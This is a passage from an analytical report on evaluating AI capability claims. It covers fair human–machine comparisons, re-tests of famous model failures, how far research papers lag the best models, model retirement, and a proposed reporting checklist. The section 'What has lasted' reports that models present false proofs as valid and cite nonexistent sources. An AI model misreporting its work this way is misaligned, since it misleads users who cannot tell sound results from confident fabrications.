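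Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use a language model to estimate the worldwide success rate from the results of a smaller group. They checked the estimates by using subgroups' results to predict those of the full samples, and report small errors for their best method. That is encouraging, but a method that works within the samples could still be wrong about people no one has tested.

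The world population is also the wrong comparison for many purposes. Hardly anyone on Earth could pass an American bar exam today, so a model that barely passed would be far above "human level" by that standard. This result wouldn't help a client choose between the model and a lawyer.

### Giving people and machines the same constraints

A comparison with the right people can still be poor if they and the model face different obstacles. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) takes his answer from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when shown an object floating in mid-air, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised. They apparently know about falling and just have poor control of their hands.

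Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words but never the grammar.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

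- *Limit the machine like a person.* Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers made programs view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.
- *Limit people like the machine.* A program may label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" because it has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people similar lists, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.
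- *Give each a suitable version of the task.* People seemed to recognise objects from small fragments in a different way from programs, until researchers let the programs work with fragments chosen for programs.

The second result is the least secure. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed Zhou and Firestone's data and disputed their conclusions, though its reviewers noted that the agreement was still above chance. Agreement above chance can still be small, so the fixed list may explain only some of the programs' strange answers.

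Firestone accepts that some failures reflect a real difference between machines and people, not an unfair comparison. For example, nine image-recognition programs of the time were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Blurry vision and a restricted list of answers couldn't account for this failure.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which the reasoning models of early 2025 mostly failed, is a good test of his argument. A person asked to dictate all 255 moves without a board or paper would almost certainly slip too, and nobody would conclude that she can't reason. Critics who draw that conclusion about a model are holding it to the inflated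 standard Buckner describes.

But a person and the model could fail for different reasons. A person would lose track because she can't remember where every disk is, whereas a model can look back at every move it has written. The fair test is to give the person a board and the model a program that displays the current position. If the person then finishes and the model still makes illegal moves, memory wasn't the model's only problem.

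The claim that "people get this wrong too" should also include how often they do. On the car-wash question, 71.5% of people answered correctly, so a model that is wrong a quarter of the time does about as well as people, and one that is always wrong does much worse. The comparison doesn't help someone who needs a reliable answer. If a model and a person both give bad advice about a medicine 30% of the time, the model is at human level on that question, but nobody should rely on either.

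Firestone's standard also applies to Astra's two scores. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information in ARC-AGI-3, but people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. Astra retained its reasoning between moves only with the adapter, so its 99.9% score is the better one to compare with human scores. The 62.7% score would be a fair comparison only if people's memories were wiped after every move and they had to rely on what they had written down.

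## What happens to published failures when new systems arrive?

A published failure applies to one version of a system, which developers usually replace within a year or two. People then try the old questions on the new version.

| Test | First result | Later result | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine prompts that GPT-2 failed | January 2020, GPT-2: 0 of 9 | June 2022, a later GPT-3: 5 to 7; 2023, GPT-4: 9 | Yes |
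| Six prompts that GPT-3 failed | August 2020, GPT-3: 0 of 6 | June 2022, a later GPT-3: 4, and one half right; 2023, GPT-4: 6 | Yes |
| The longer list that contains those six | August 2020, GPT-3: 45% of 157 runs | June 2022, a later GPT-3: 50% of 80 runs | Yes, apart from corrected typos |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad | Spring 2025, six models: at most 5% | May 2026, GPT-5.5: 98% | No, the next year's problems |
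| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | May 2025, best model: 3.0% | July 2026, best model: above 90% | Same test |
| Car wash, DeepSeek R1 | April 2026: wrong | May 2026: right | Yes, one run each |
| Car wash, Mistral's default model | March 2026: right in 2 of 3 modes | May 2026: right in 0 of 3 | Yes, one run per mode |

Most of these failures went away, but the re-tests differ greatly in how much they prove.

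### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In January 2020 Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, including a set of short prompts that GPT-2 had continued badly. For a prompt about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For one about a person who grew up in Mykonos, it wrote that the person spoke fluent Creole. The article also includes some successes, such as fluent Italian for somebody from Rome. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a system can learn about the world from huge amounts of text with nothing built in, and judged that it had failed.

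GPT-3 came out a few months later, and forum users who put the same questions to it reported that it did well. One of them wrote the questions as an interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking. GPT-3 had Hawking say that three plates with one cookie each hold eight cookies, then wrote the interviewer's next line too, which corrected him. The user counted this as a success, though a strict marker would have marked it wrong because the first answer was eight.

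In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the GPT-2 prompts on a newer version of GPT-3, as he describes in *My Bet* (2022). He counted five clear successes and two debatable ones. He also tried a similar question alongside each prompt to check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, and found no sign that it had.

His marking was fairly generous. He passed a continuation in which somebody who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent German but isn't a native speaker. He also reworded some prompts the model had failed and got better answers. He may well be right that those prompts were badly phrased, but rewording only the failures can raise a score and never lower it.

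Alexander then re-ran the six failures from Marcus and Davis's magazine article about GPT-3 and counted four right, one half right and one wrong. Of the four he counted right, only the grape juice and the dry cleaner's are possible signs of improvement. The full results from 2020 show that GPT-3 had already passed the other two, the dining table and the lemonade, when Marcus and Davis ran them at their other setting.

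By 2023 the improvement was much harder to dispute. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 answered all 15 of these prompts correctly. The 2022 model had clearly passed nine, or 60%. A model with a 60% chance of passing each prompt would pass all 15 only about once in 2,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

GPT-4 may have done better on the prompts because it was trained on them. They were famous by then, and one commenter strongly suspected that OpenAI had included them in GPT-4's training data. Another pointed out that the web pages discussing them mostly quote GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on those pages wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. The person who ran the test tried a couple of reworded prompts and saw no drop in performance. Two rewordings aren't many, but together with Alexander's similar questions they make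 it less likely that OpenAI had patched only these prompts.

### Eighty prompts, two years later

Alexander's post led Davis and Marcus to repeat their whole list. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they ran each of 80 prompts once on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, but a difference that small could easily be luck.

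They noticed improvements that the count doesn't measure. The new version gave fewer bizarre answers, wandered off the subject less and varied less between runs. But it failed prompts that the old one had passed. Asked how many frogs are on a log if two of six leave and three more join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

They objected mainly that Alexander had re-tested only failures. Such re-testing can show that a model has improved but not that it has got worse, and even an unchanged model will pass some tests it previously failed, just by luck.

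Davis and Marcus don't say how many prompts changed in each direction. Matching up the first 22 prompts in their two lists, which mostly concern food, drink and household objects, gives this:

| 2022 grades compared with | Better | Worse | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, most probable continuation | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-3 in 2020, with some randomness | 9 | 2 | 10 |

(The second row has 21 prompts because one ran at only one setting in 2020.)

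Someone could use the first row to argue that GPT-3 had deteriorated and the second to argue that it had improved a lot. The second comparison is fairer, since the 2022 run also used some randomness. But switching from one setting to the other in August 2020 changed 14 of the 21 grades, more than the 11 that two years of development changed.

Even whether a new system scores better or worse on a prompt can be misleading. In four of the prompts, someone adds a little of another substance to cranberry juice and drinks it. In 2020, at the first setting, GPT-3's continuations had the drinker hospitalized after adding bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and dead after adding grape juice. Marcus and Davis graded the first three answers as successes and the grape juice answer as a failure, although GPT-3 had predicted serious harm every time and shown no sign of distinguishing between the liquids.

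In 2022 the model had the drinker spit out the bleach and the lubricant, and said the grape juice would probably be fine. It wrongly said the suntan lotion had no effect. Its grades were two successes, one flawed answer and one failure, which was fewer successes than before. But it now distinguished grape juice from bleach, which was the point of the original example.

The grading may also have lowered the new version's score. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it often gave advice where the old one would have continued the story. When told that a restaurant had forgotten the spoon for a bowl of soup, the new version suggested asking the waiter for one, or for a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus graded this a failure because of the fork. Other failures were clear, such as a continuation in which a meeting that started at 3:30 went on for over an hour, yet the narrator still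 got to the station in time for a 4:30 train.

Alexander thought every deficiency Marcus named was corrected in the next model, within a year or two, so none of the examples could reveal a permanent limit. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because he and Davis could still easily make the new systems fail.

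### From 5% to 98% on a mathematics olympiad

The GPT-3 prompts were informal, and the same people wrote and graded them. A much better test appeared in March 2025 in *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Models already did very well at competitions that require only a numerical answer, but this olympiad, which is for school students, requires full proofs.

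Each model tried every problem four times. Two graders with olympiad experience independently marked each solution out of seven points, using a marking scheme agreed beforehand. The first six models averaged between 0.9 and 2.0 points out of a possible 42.

Petrov and colleagues later added five more models:

| Model | Average score out of 42 | Out before the problems were public? |
|---|---|---|
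| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | Yes |
| o3 | 9.1 | No |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | No |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available when the problems came out, and adding it alone raised the best score from 2.0 to 10.3. That part of the improvement came from testing another existing model. An update raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 2.0 to 12.6, but by then the problems had been public for about two months and might have been in its training data.

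The next results came from new problems. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the bibliography of *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). The same bibliography lists a paper whose title claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro could also win gold there. If that is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor score in spring, 10.3 out of 42, was partly due to how the model was prompted and run.

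*Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes MathArena, a website that keeps testing new models on new mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA olympiad. The problems were new, so it can't have achieved this by reusing memorised 2025 answers.

The grading changed in 2026, when a panel of language models marked the solutions first and the researchers then reviewed every one by hand. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues had found that models make poor graders. o3-mini gave one model 23.8 points for solutions that experts had marked at 1.2. Without the hand review, this would be a serious problem for the 98% score. Both exams also have only six problems, but grading errors could not plausibly explain the rise from 5% to 98%.

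Petrov and colleagues wrote that "current" models were far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning. That was a fair description of most of the models they tested, and later models don't change that. But anyone who quoted it a year later as a fact about AI would have been wrong.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose just as quickly, from 3.0% to above 90% in 14 months, passing the average human tester's 60%. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, so a developer couldn't have achieved this by correcting a few famous mistakes, though training on many similar puzzles might have helped.

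### When an update makes things worse

The car-wash question is much newer, and its re-tests are weaker. Horrocks asked each system once in each mode, through the ordinary chat apps.

In April 2026, DeepSeek R1 reasoned that the car had to be at the car wash, but then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. In May, after an update, it still treated the question as a riddle but recommended driving. Horrocks doesn't claim that DeepSeek fixed the model because of the test. The update may not have fixed anything, because a model that is right half the time would give a wrong answer and then a right one in 25% of such pairs.

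Mistral's app, by contrast, got worse. In March its default model was right in two of three modes, and one of the correct answers was a research report with 56 sources. In late April Mistral replaced it with a newer model, Medium 3.5, which was right in none of the three modes in May. One answer treated the dirty car as if it were already clean, and another asked four questions without choosing.

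This is the clearest published example here of a newer model doing worse on the same question, but it comes from only six runs. If the two models were equally good, both correct answers would fall in March by chance 20% of the time. The frog example is even weaker evidence because it has only one reported answer from each year. To show that an ability got worse, a tester would have to run both versions many times with the same settings.

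A newer model can fail a test that older models in its family pass. With thinking switched on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 passed in May, while GPT-5.4 failed, as it had in March. Davis and Marcus warned of this in 2022. Developers release a model if it is better on average at what they measure, and nobody checks that it can still do everything its predecessor did.

The app can also change the answer while the model stays the same. With thinking off, GPT-5.2 recommended walking in ChatGPT and driving in Microsoft's Copilot. For Copilot, Horrocks had added an instruction to ignore files and the web and use "only your own reasoning", which may explain the difference. A user who switched apps could easily have mistaken the new answer for an improvement in the model.

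### What has lasted

Some kinds of failure have survived several generations. The best documented is that models present bad proofs as good ones.

In 2025, Petrov and colleagues noted that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models they tested almost always claimed they had. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it couldn't give a rigorous solution. A year later, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that models "frequently claim to prove false statements". MathArena's BrokenArXiv test has 87 items that check for this.

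Citations show a similar pattern over a longer period. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited nonexistent sources in its 2025 olympiad proofs. In October 2026, First Proof's referees still found the citations inadequate in most of GPT-6 Astra's solutions. The problem has lasted into late 2026 if invented sources and missing credit count as the same failure, but they may not, since a model could stop inventing papers and still fail to credit real ones.

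Whether false claims of success have become rarer depends on how you count them. Suppose an older model fails 95 of 100 problems and a newer one fails two, and both claim success every time. Both models falsely claim success in 100% of their failures, so a critic can say that nothing has changed. But false claims have fallen from 95% to 2% of all answers, so a supporter can say that the problem has nearly gone.

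People who use the model will see far fewer false proofs than before, but the model's confidence still won't help them spot the ones that remain. On research problems, where the model fails more often, they will see more false proofs than the olympiad score suggests.

Failing to notice that a task is impossible is another failure that may persist. GPT-3 made such mistakes in 2020, and in July 2026 even the best model on SaliTrap failed on nearly half of the traps. But SaliTrap used filtered questions, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 later caught every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's engineering test. The failure certainly persisted into mid-2026, though the evidence that it persists in the newest models is much weaker.

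### Fixed examples and lasting classes

Alexander describes a cycle in which a critic finds tasks that a model fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does the tasks, and the critic finds new ones. Marcus answers that what matters is whether the same general kinds of failure recur, not whether a new model repeats earlier mistakes on "the specific strings" he and Davis tested. He sorts the GPT-3 failures into biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs, and says no system had solved any of these.

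Alexander and Marcus agree on several points. Alexander grants that Marcus may be right that models like GPT-3 lack something. He points out that an improved ELIZA could stop making one silly mistake and still have nothing like human intelligence. Marcus grants that later models get more examples right. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, but according to *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander refused because he expected them to succeed.

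The bet couldn't have settled much anyway, because a critic with a whole day can find enough failures for an article even in a fairly reliable model.

A better test would define a class of questions in advance, use fresh examples for every new model, and record every result. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 15% to 5%, that kind of failure is disappearing, even though critics can still find examples. If models stop failing the famous questions but still fail about 40% of fresh ones, Marcus is right that developers are fixing examples without fixing the cause. One commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* argued similarly that if some class of problems will stay hard, somebody should be able to build a benchmark that models keep failing.

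In mathematics, the evidence favours Alexander's side. Olympiad scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect, even though the olympiad uses new problems each year. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the average across all of MathArena's tests rose from 45% to 84% in a year, though it estimates some scores for models that weren't run on every test. The ARC-AGI-2 results support the same conclusion for visual puzzles.

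The evidence of improvement is much less clear for everyday reasoning. The re-tests mostly use famous questions, which developers may have trained on, or questions chosen because models fail them. Progress on olympiad proofs doesn't settle the question, because a model can write a proof and still tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

How long a class of failures counts as unsolved also depends on how broadly it is defined. "Physical reasoning" covers nearly every question about objects, so one mistake a year would be enough to keep it on a list of unsolved problems, even though people make such mistakes too. A class with only one question will come off the list as soon as a model gets that question right.

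Describing a class of failures is more useful if the description includes a cause. In 2023 Marcus pointed out GPT-4's mistakes with the third word or letter of a sentence. One commenter attributed these to trouble with strings of characters, not with numbers. If so, GPT-4 should be able to give the third digit of the third three-digit prime, which is 7, and the commenter reported that it could. Such an explanation predicts which questions a model will get right as well as wrong, so new results can count against it.

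The two sides may also disagree about which systems count. Marcus was talking about systems with basically the same design and more data, and made an exception for hybrids that combine a language model with explicit symbols and rules. Later models reason at length before they answer, and many use tools. A February 2025 forum post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argued that reasoning models are much better at tasks like those he cited because they can check their work, but are still language models with extra training. People who accept that description will count these models' successes against Marcus, while those who think the extra training changed the design can say that he was right about the older kind.

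Lists of old failures can't show how often published failures persist in new systems, because the people who compile the lists choose which failures to include. People re-test the failures that became famous, which developers are most likely to have noticed. People who collect persistent failures remove each one as soon as a model gets it right.

Suppose critics publish 100 failures, and each new generation of models fixes 60% of those that remain, purely at random. After three generations, about six are left. A supporter could list the 94 that were fixed, and a critic could list the six that survived and call them fundamental. Both lists would be accurate, and both would come from the same steady improvement. The next generation would test the critic's claim. It should fix three or four of the six if they survived by chance, and fewer if they share a deeper cause.

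## How old is the evidence, and how should a test be dated?

Bowman (2022) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often make language systems look less capable than they are. A finding about an old or weak system may be correct when it appears, but it becomes misleading when others cite it as a fact about current systems.

Bowman's clearest example begins in 2017, when Jia and Liang tested programs that answer questions about a short passage. They used a simple algorithm to add distracting text to the passages. People could still answer the questions, but the best program's score fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. In 2020 Linzen cited this as evidence about "current deep learning systems". But XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69 on the same altered passages, which cut the shortfall from 100 by about half.

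A milder version of the problem is much more common. Bowman took a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none studied a model newer than summer 2019. Five studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, from 2020, scored 96%. Someone who reads widely in such a field will compare the newest systems' successes with the weaknesses of much older ones, and may conclude that the successes aren't real.

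Bowman may be too generous in thinking that researchers overcorrect because they are tired of hype. Anyone who presents a new method has a reason to make the existing ones look bad, and some of Bowman's examples fit this motive better. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for instance, cited a supposed limit of language models to justify a training technique of their own. Other researchers may have copied an old description of a result without checking which model it concerned. Requiring these researchers to name the model would help, while warning them about the dangers of fighting hype wouldn't help much.

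Bowman proposes, roughly, that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures, because developers try to carry successes over to the next model. But they don't always manage it, and a success can depend on the settings, so favourable results need the same details.

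### A scale for comparing models

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the models tested in thousands of papers with the best ones available at the time. This comparison requires a single scale for all models, so they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch AI calculates the index from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, so it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the technical details. The method estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a model gains more from doing well on a hard benchmark than on an easy one. In its basic form, a model's expected score is

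1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. An ECI value on its own is "an abstract number", as Epoch AI puts it, and only the differences between models mean anything. Even the same difference can matter a lot on one test and hardly at all on another. Here are two invented benchmarks, both with a = 0.2:

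| Benchmark difficulty | Model with 150 points | Model 10.45 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 73% | 25% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 98% |

A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ and says that its intervals depend on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. That is a fair reason not to read too much into the exact numbers, but Gringras and Salahshoor repeated their main analyses with two other scales, including Chatbot Arena ratings, and got results in the same direction each time.

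### How far behind the papers are

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The main fields were medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

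For each paper, they subtracted the ECI of the most capable model tested from that of the best model publicly available when the test took place. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was zero in 2,174 papers, or 17%.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, while the models researchers used improved about two-thirds as fast.

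The size of the median gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor could get the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and 18.4% of those texts gave a test date (28% in medicine, 5% in coding). If a paper gave no date, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because fewer of the newer models existed then.

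| Assumed test date, where the paper gives none | Median gap |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only the 746 scorable papers with a stated date | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't depend on guessed dates, but it may not describe the other papers, because researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to use recent models. Alternatively, 180 days may be too short, which would make the main estimate too high. Nobody can tell which without the missing dates. The evidence that most papers lag behind is strong, but the typical gap could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 15 points.

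Vague model names add more uncertainty. In 995 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older. Only 207 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others listed only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5 even though the website had long since switched to newer models. When they instead guessed the model from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

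One of the study's results depended on a single day. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference between the two was 12.63 points. Most of these pairs were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the study's database lists as released exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI puts GPT-4's release one day earlier. With that date, the two models are 91 days apart, so the pairs no longer qualify and the median drops to 8.54 points.

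### Claims about "AI" in general

Testing an old model is less of a problem when the paper clearly states which model it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class. They corrected for their software's mistakes using a sample of 231 papers that two people labelled by hand. The two sometimes disagreed, and the estimate would be 50.2% using only one person's labels or 58.6% using only the other's. The odds that an abstract made such a broad claim rose by about 23% a year.

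A general claim is sometimes justified. The count doesn't distinguish a paper that tested a dozen leading models from one that tested a single weak model. But a doctor who reads only that "AI fails at diagnosis" can't tell which kind of paper the claim comes from.

The abstracts also leave out settings that affect the result. Of the 1,044 abstracts that covered models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% stated whether it was on, compared with 21.2% of the full papers.

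Gringras and Salahshoor found no statistically significant evidence that papers with unfavourable conclusions tested models further behind the best ones than papers with favourable conclusions did. They planned the test before collecting the data and predicted such a gap, which might arise if critics chose old models because they fail more often. After allowing for field, year and journal, the models in unfavourable papers were 0.29 points closer to the best models (95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away; p = 0.25).

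This doesn't prove that the groups are equal. The researchers used a language model to classify papers as favourable or not, and its agreement with the human labels was slightly below the standard they had set. But if critics usually picked much older models than supporters did, the difference should have shown up in a sample of over 12,000 papers. Supporters' papers were out of date too. Old successes probably understate what current models can do, and current models may now succeed where older ones failed.

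Gringras and Salahshoor warn that testing a model behind the frontier doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusions wrong. They didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. A paper whose model lags the frontier by 20 points could still be right about today's systems if the task is hard for all of them.

### Forty papers, dated by hand

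Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, measured the same problem in days instead of capability points. He collected 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated how old the newest model in each was on the day the study appeared. The median age was 281 days, and the range was 11 to 939. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

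Even a new preprint or a quickly published article may cover only old models. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. On 15 July 2026, researchers posted three preprints whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one model already had a public successor from the same family when the study appeared. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model they used, and only three clearly re-ran some of their tests on a newer model.

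Iacono examined only 40 studies, which he chose to cover a wide variety of tasks, not at random, and he coded all of them himself. His figures therefore can't establish how common the problem is beyond those studies. Better evidence of a trend comes from *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), which covers 11,628 publications about language models in medicine. Gringras and Salahshoor note that it also found a growing delay between a model's release and the publication of studies about it.

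### When nobody can run the model again

Most of the models in these papers run only on their developers' computers. When a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer send it questions.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 medical papers. In about 42% of cases, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out, or was due to retire it within two years. Where a retirement date was known, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

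In 256 cases (2.9%), the model had been retired before the paper was published. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, for example, and a third of the 172 papers that used it were published after that.

The 42% probably understates the eventual loss. A paper published three years before its model's retirement isn't counted, but its readers will also lose access to the model when it is retired. Nearly 78% of the mentions were of commercial models whose developers don't release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Wolfrath and colleagues also excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and nobody could reliably repeat those studies even while the models were running.

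Retirement matters because a published score often leaves questions that can be settled only by running the model again. Suppose a paper reports that a model failed 60% of the questions, and another researcher suspects that the prompt was misleading. If the model is still available, she can test it with a different prompt. If it isn't, she can check the grading of any saved answers, but she can't find out how the model would have done with a better prompt. She could try a newer model, but if it succeeds, she won't know whether the prompt or the model made the difference.

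OpenAI retired GPT-3 in January 2024, according to Wolfrath and colleagues, so outsiders can no longer repeat the 2020 tests on the same model. Even if someone found a list of the prompts that Marcus and Davis dropped, outsiders couldn't run those on it either.

A model can also change without being retired. A company may update it under the same name, or change the hidden instructions in its app, without telling anyone. Such a change may be why Claude Opus 5 did much worse in one of Yang and Wang's four runs on impossible engineering problems than in the other three.

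Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that people will need to repeat years later, and storing a copy of the weights with the paper. That would keep the model available, although a later researcher would still need the original prompts and settings. The recommendation is less useful for claims about the best AI systems, because many of those are available only from their developers, and a study of a different model that is easier to archive wouldn't test such claims.

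### Five dates

A *snapshot* is a dated version of a model that doesn't change after its release. Readers can confuse its date with four others. This example uses real GPT-4o dates and an invented study.

| Date | Example | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | May 2024 | When the first version of GPT-4o came out |
| Snapshot | 6 August 2024 | Which version the researchers tested |
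| Test | September 2024 | Which rival models and product features existed at the time |
| Publication | October 2025 | When other people could read the result |
| Citation | June 2026 | When somebody used it as evidence |

In June 2026, the result in the 2025 paper is 21 months old, though a reader who sees the citation may assume it is about eight months old. GPT-5 came out two months before the paper did.

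Readers need both the test date and the model's snapshot date, because people often run new tests on old models, and the app or harness around a model can change while the snapshot stays the same. If the test took several weeks, the paper should give the first and last days. If the test is supposed to be new to the model, readers also need to know when the questions became public.

Iacono suggests a simple pattern for reporting results, "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C". Take the undated claim "Language models can't give sensible everyday advice". With invented details, a dated version could read:

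> Between 9 and 11 June 2026, we asked Model M (snapshot of 4 May 2026) whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 17 of 20 separate conversations. We used the company's programming interface, with reasoning off, a temperature of 1, no system instructions, and no web search or other tools. Our harness sent the question once per conversation, without retries. Two people graded the full replies.

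(Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of words.)

The dated version is much longer, but both critics and supporters of the model can use the result. Someone who thinks the model needed time to reason can repeat the test with reasoning switched on and everything else unchanged. A reader can work out from the number of runs that the failure rate on this question is probably between about 62% and 97%. The dated version also clearly shows that the original claim went far beyond the evidence, which came from one question and one model.

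Claims of success need the same treatment. "AI has mastered ARC-AGI-3" could become "In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's private games in a single run, at high reasoning effort, with a harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves". A reader can then see why someone else reports 62.7% for the same model.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to ask for these details routinely. Their proposed checklist, VERSIO-AI, has 13 items:

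- *The model*: its exact version, how the researchers accessed it, and when they ran the test.
- *The comparison*: why they chose this model over others in the family, whether they present it as a frontier model or as one that people commonly use, and what they compared it with.
- *The settings*: whether reasoning was on and how much of it the model could do, plus the tools, the harness and the prompts.
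- *The result*: the randomness settings, the number of runs per question, and whether the conclusion fits the evidence.

They would let an editor reject a paper without review if it left out the exact model version, a description that fits the model's place in the range, or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. A paper that tested a small, cheap model and called it "frontier" would fail the second requirement. They estimate that meeting all three would take about two sentences.

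The test date isn't among the three, which is strange, because so many papers omit it that Gringras and Salahshoor's own main result ranges from 3.83 to 14.84. The separate VERSIO-AI specification does require a paper to give the test date, along with the version. They acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the two rules. The specification's rule seems better for anyone who wants to know how old a result is, and a date takes only a few words.

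Researchers could report more than they do. Only 36 of 3,052 full papers, or 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Medical researchers already have similar checklists, but these haven't guaranteed complete reports. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals. Nearly 97% of those papers gave the model's version, but only about half gave the date of the test or the exact prompt.

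A checklist also can't make a test good, since researchers could satisfy it by describing a terrible prompt in full. People who use ordinary chat apps can't always find out the details it requires. Iacono tried to apply his own reporting rules to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which had helped him with his paper, but ChatGPT didn't show him which snapshot of the model he was using.

Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why researchers so often test older models. Slow publication, the price of the newest models and limited access could contribute. They suggest that research funders pay for access to better models. If cost is the main obstacle, a reporting rule would help readers recognise old evidence but would not make the evidence newer.

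### Which findings age slowly?

Iacono uses *claim currency* to mean how well a conclusion is still supported after the systems it was based on have changed. He distinguishes this from the model's age, because two findings about the same old model can become outdated at very different rates.

| Kind of finding | How quickly it is likely to age |
|---|---|
| Scores, rankings, and claims that AI can or can't do a task | Quickly, after a major new model or a change of harness |
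| How a product behaves, such as what it refuses, how fast it is and what it costs | Quickly, after a change to the product |
| Why models make certain mistakes, or how prompts affect them | It varies, since a pattern can outlast the score |
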